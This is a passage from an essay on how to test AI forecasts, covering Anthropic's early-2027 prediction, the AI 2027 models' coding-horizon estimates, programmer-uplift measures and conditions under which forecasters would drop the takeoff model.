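Following the fourth rule takes more work than it seems. Anthropic had predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all. But the post had to clarify what "powerful AI" meant before anyone could judge whether the prediction had failed, and it expressed the wish that Anthropic had also published predictions about earlier steps.

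AI 2027 has some published predictions, but its two models give different answers about what the scenario's pace implies. On a typical run of the original model, the 80 percent coding horizon should reach about three working weeks by the end of 2026. On a run of the newer model that was adjusted to match the scenario's dates, it should reach about a year. A result of four months would be far ahead of the first prediction and far behind the second, so the authors need to choose which model to use before they see the result. Kokotajlo's August estimates offer a clearer test, because they imply that programmers' uplift should rise from 2 to about 3 by mid-January 2027 and 5 by mid-June. Someone would have to measure the uplift with controlled trials, since staff surveys are too unreliable.

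Forecasters can also commit in advance to how their own uncertainty should change. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should reduce the uncertainty about when an automated coder will arrive. An author answered that on average it should, "or else we're messing something up", but that uncertainty could easily grow if progress looked slower, because the possible dates would then spread over more years. So a wider range after one slow year would not by itself suggest a fault in the model, but ranges that kept widening whatever the data showed would.

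The fifth rule should apply to the hard core as well as the dates. AI 2027 could say that its authors will drop the takeoff model if AI does nearly all the coding and experimental work at a leading company for a year, computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, and software improves no faster than it did when people did that work. If the automated coder only arrived late, only the dates would have to change. If the condition were met, the authors could still look for a new explanation, but they would have to present it as a new model with its own record.
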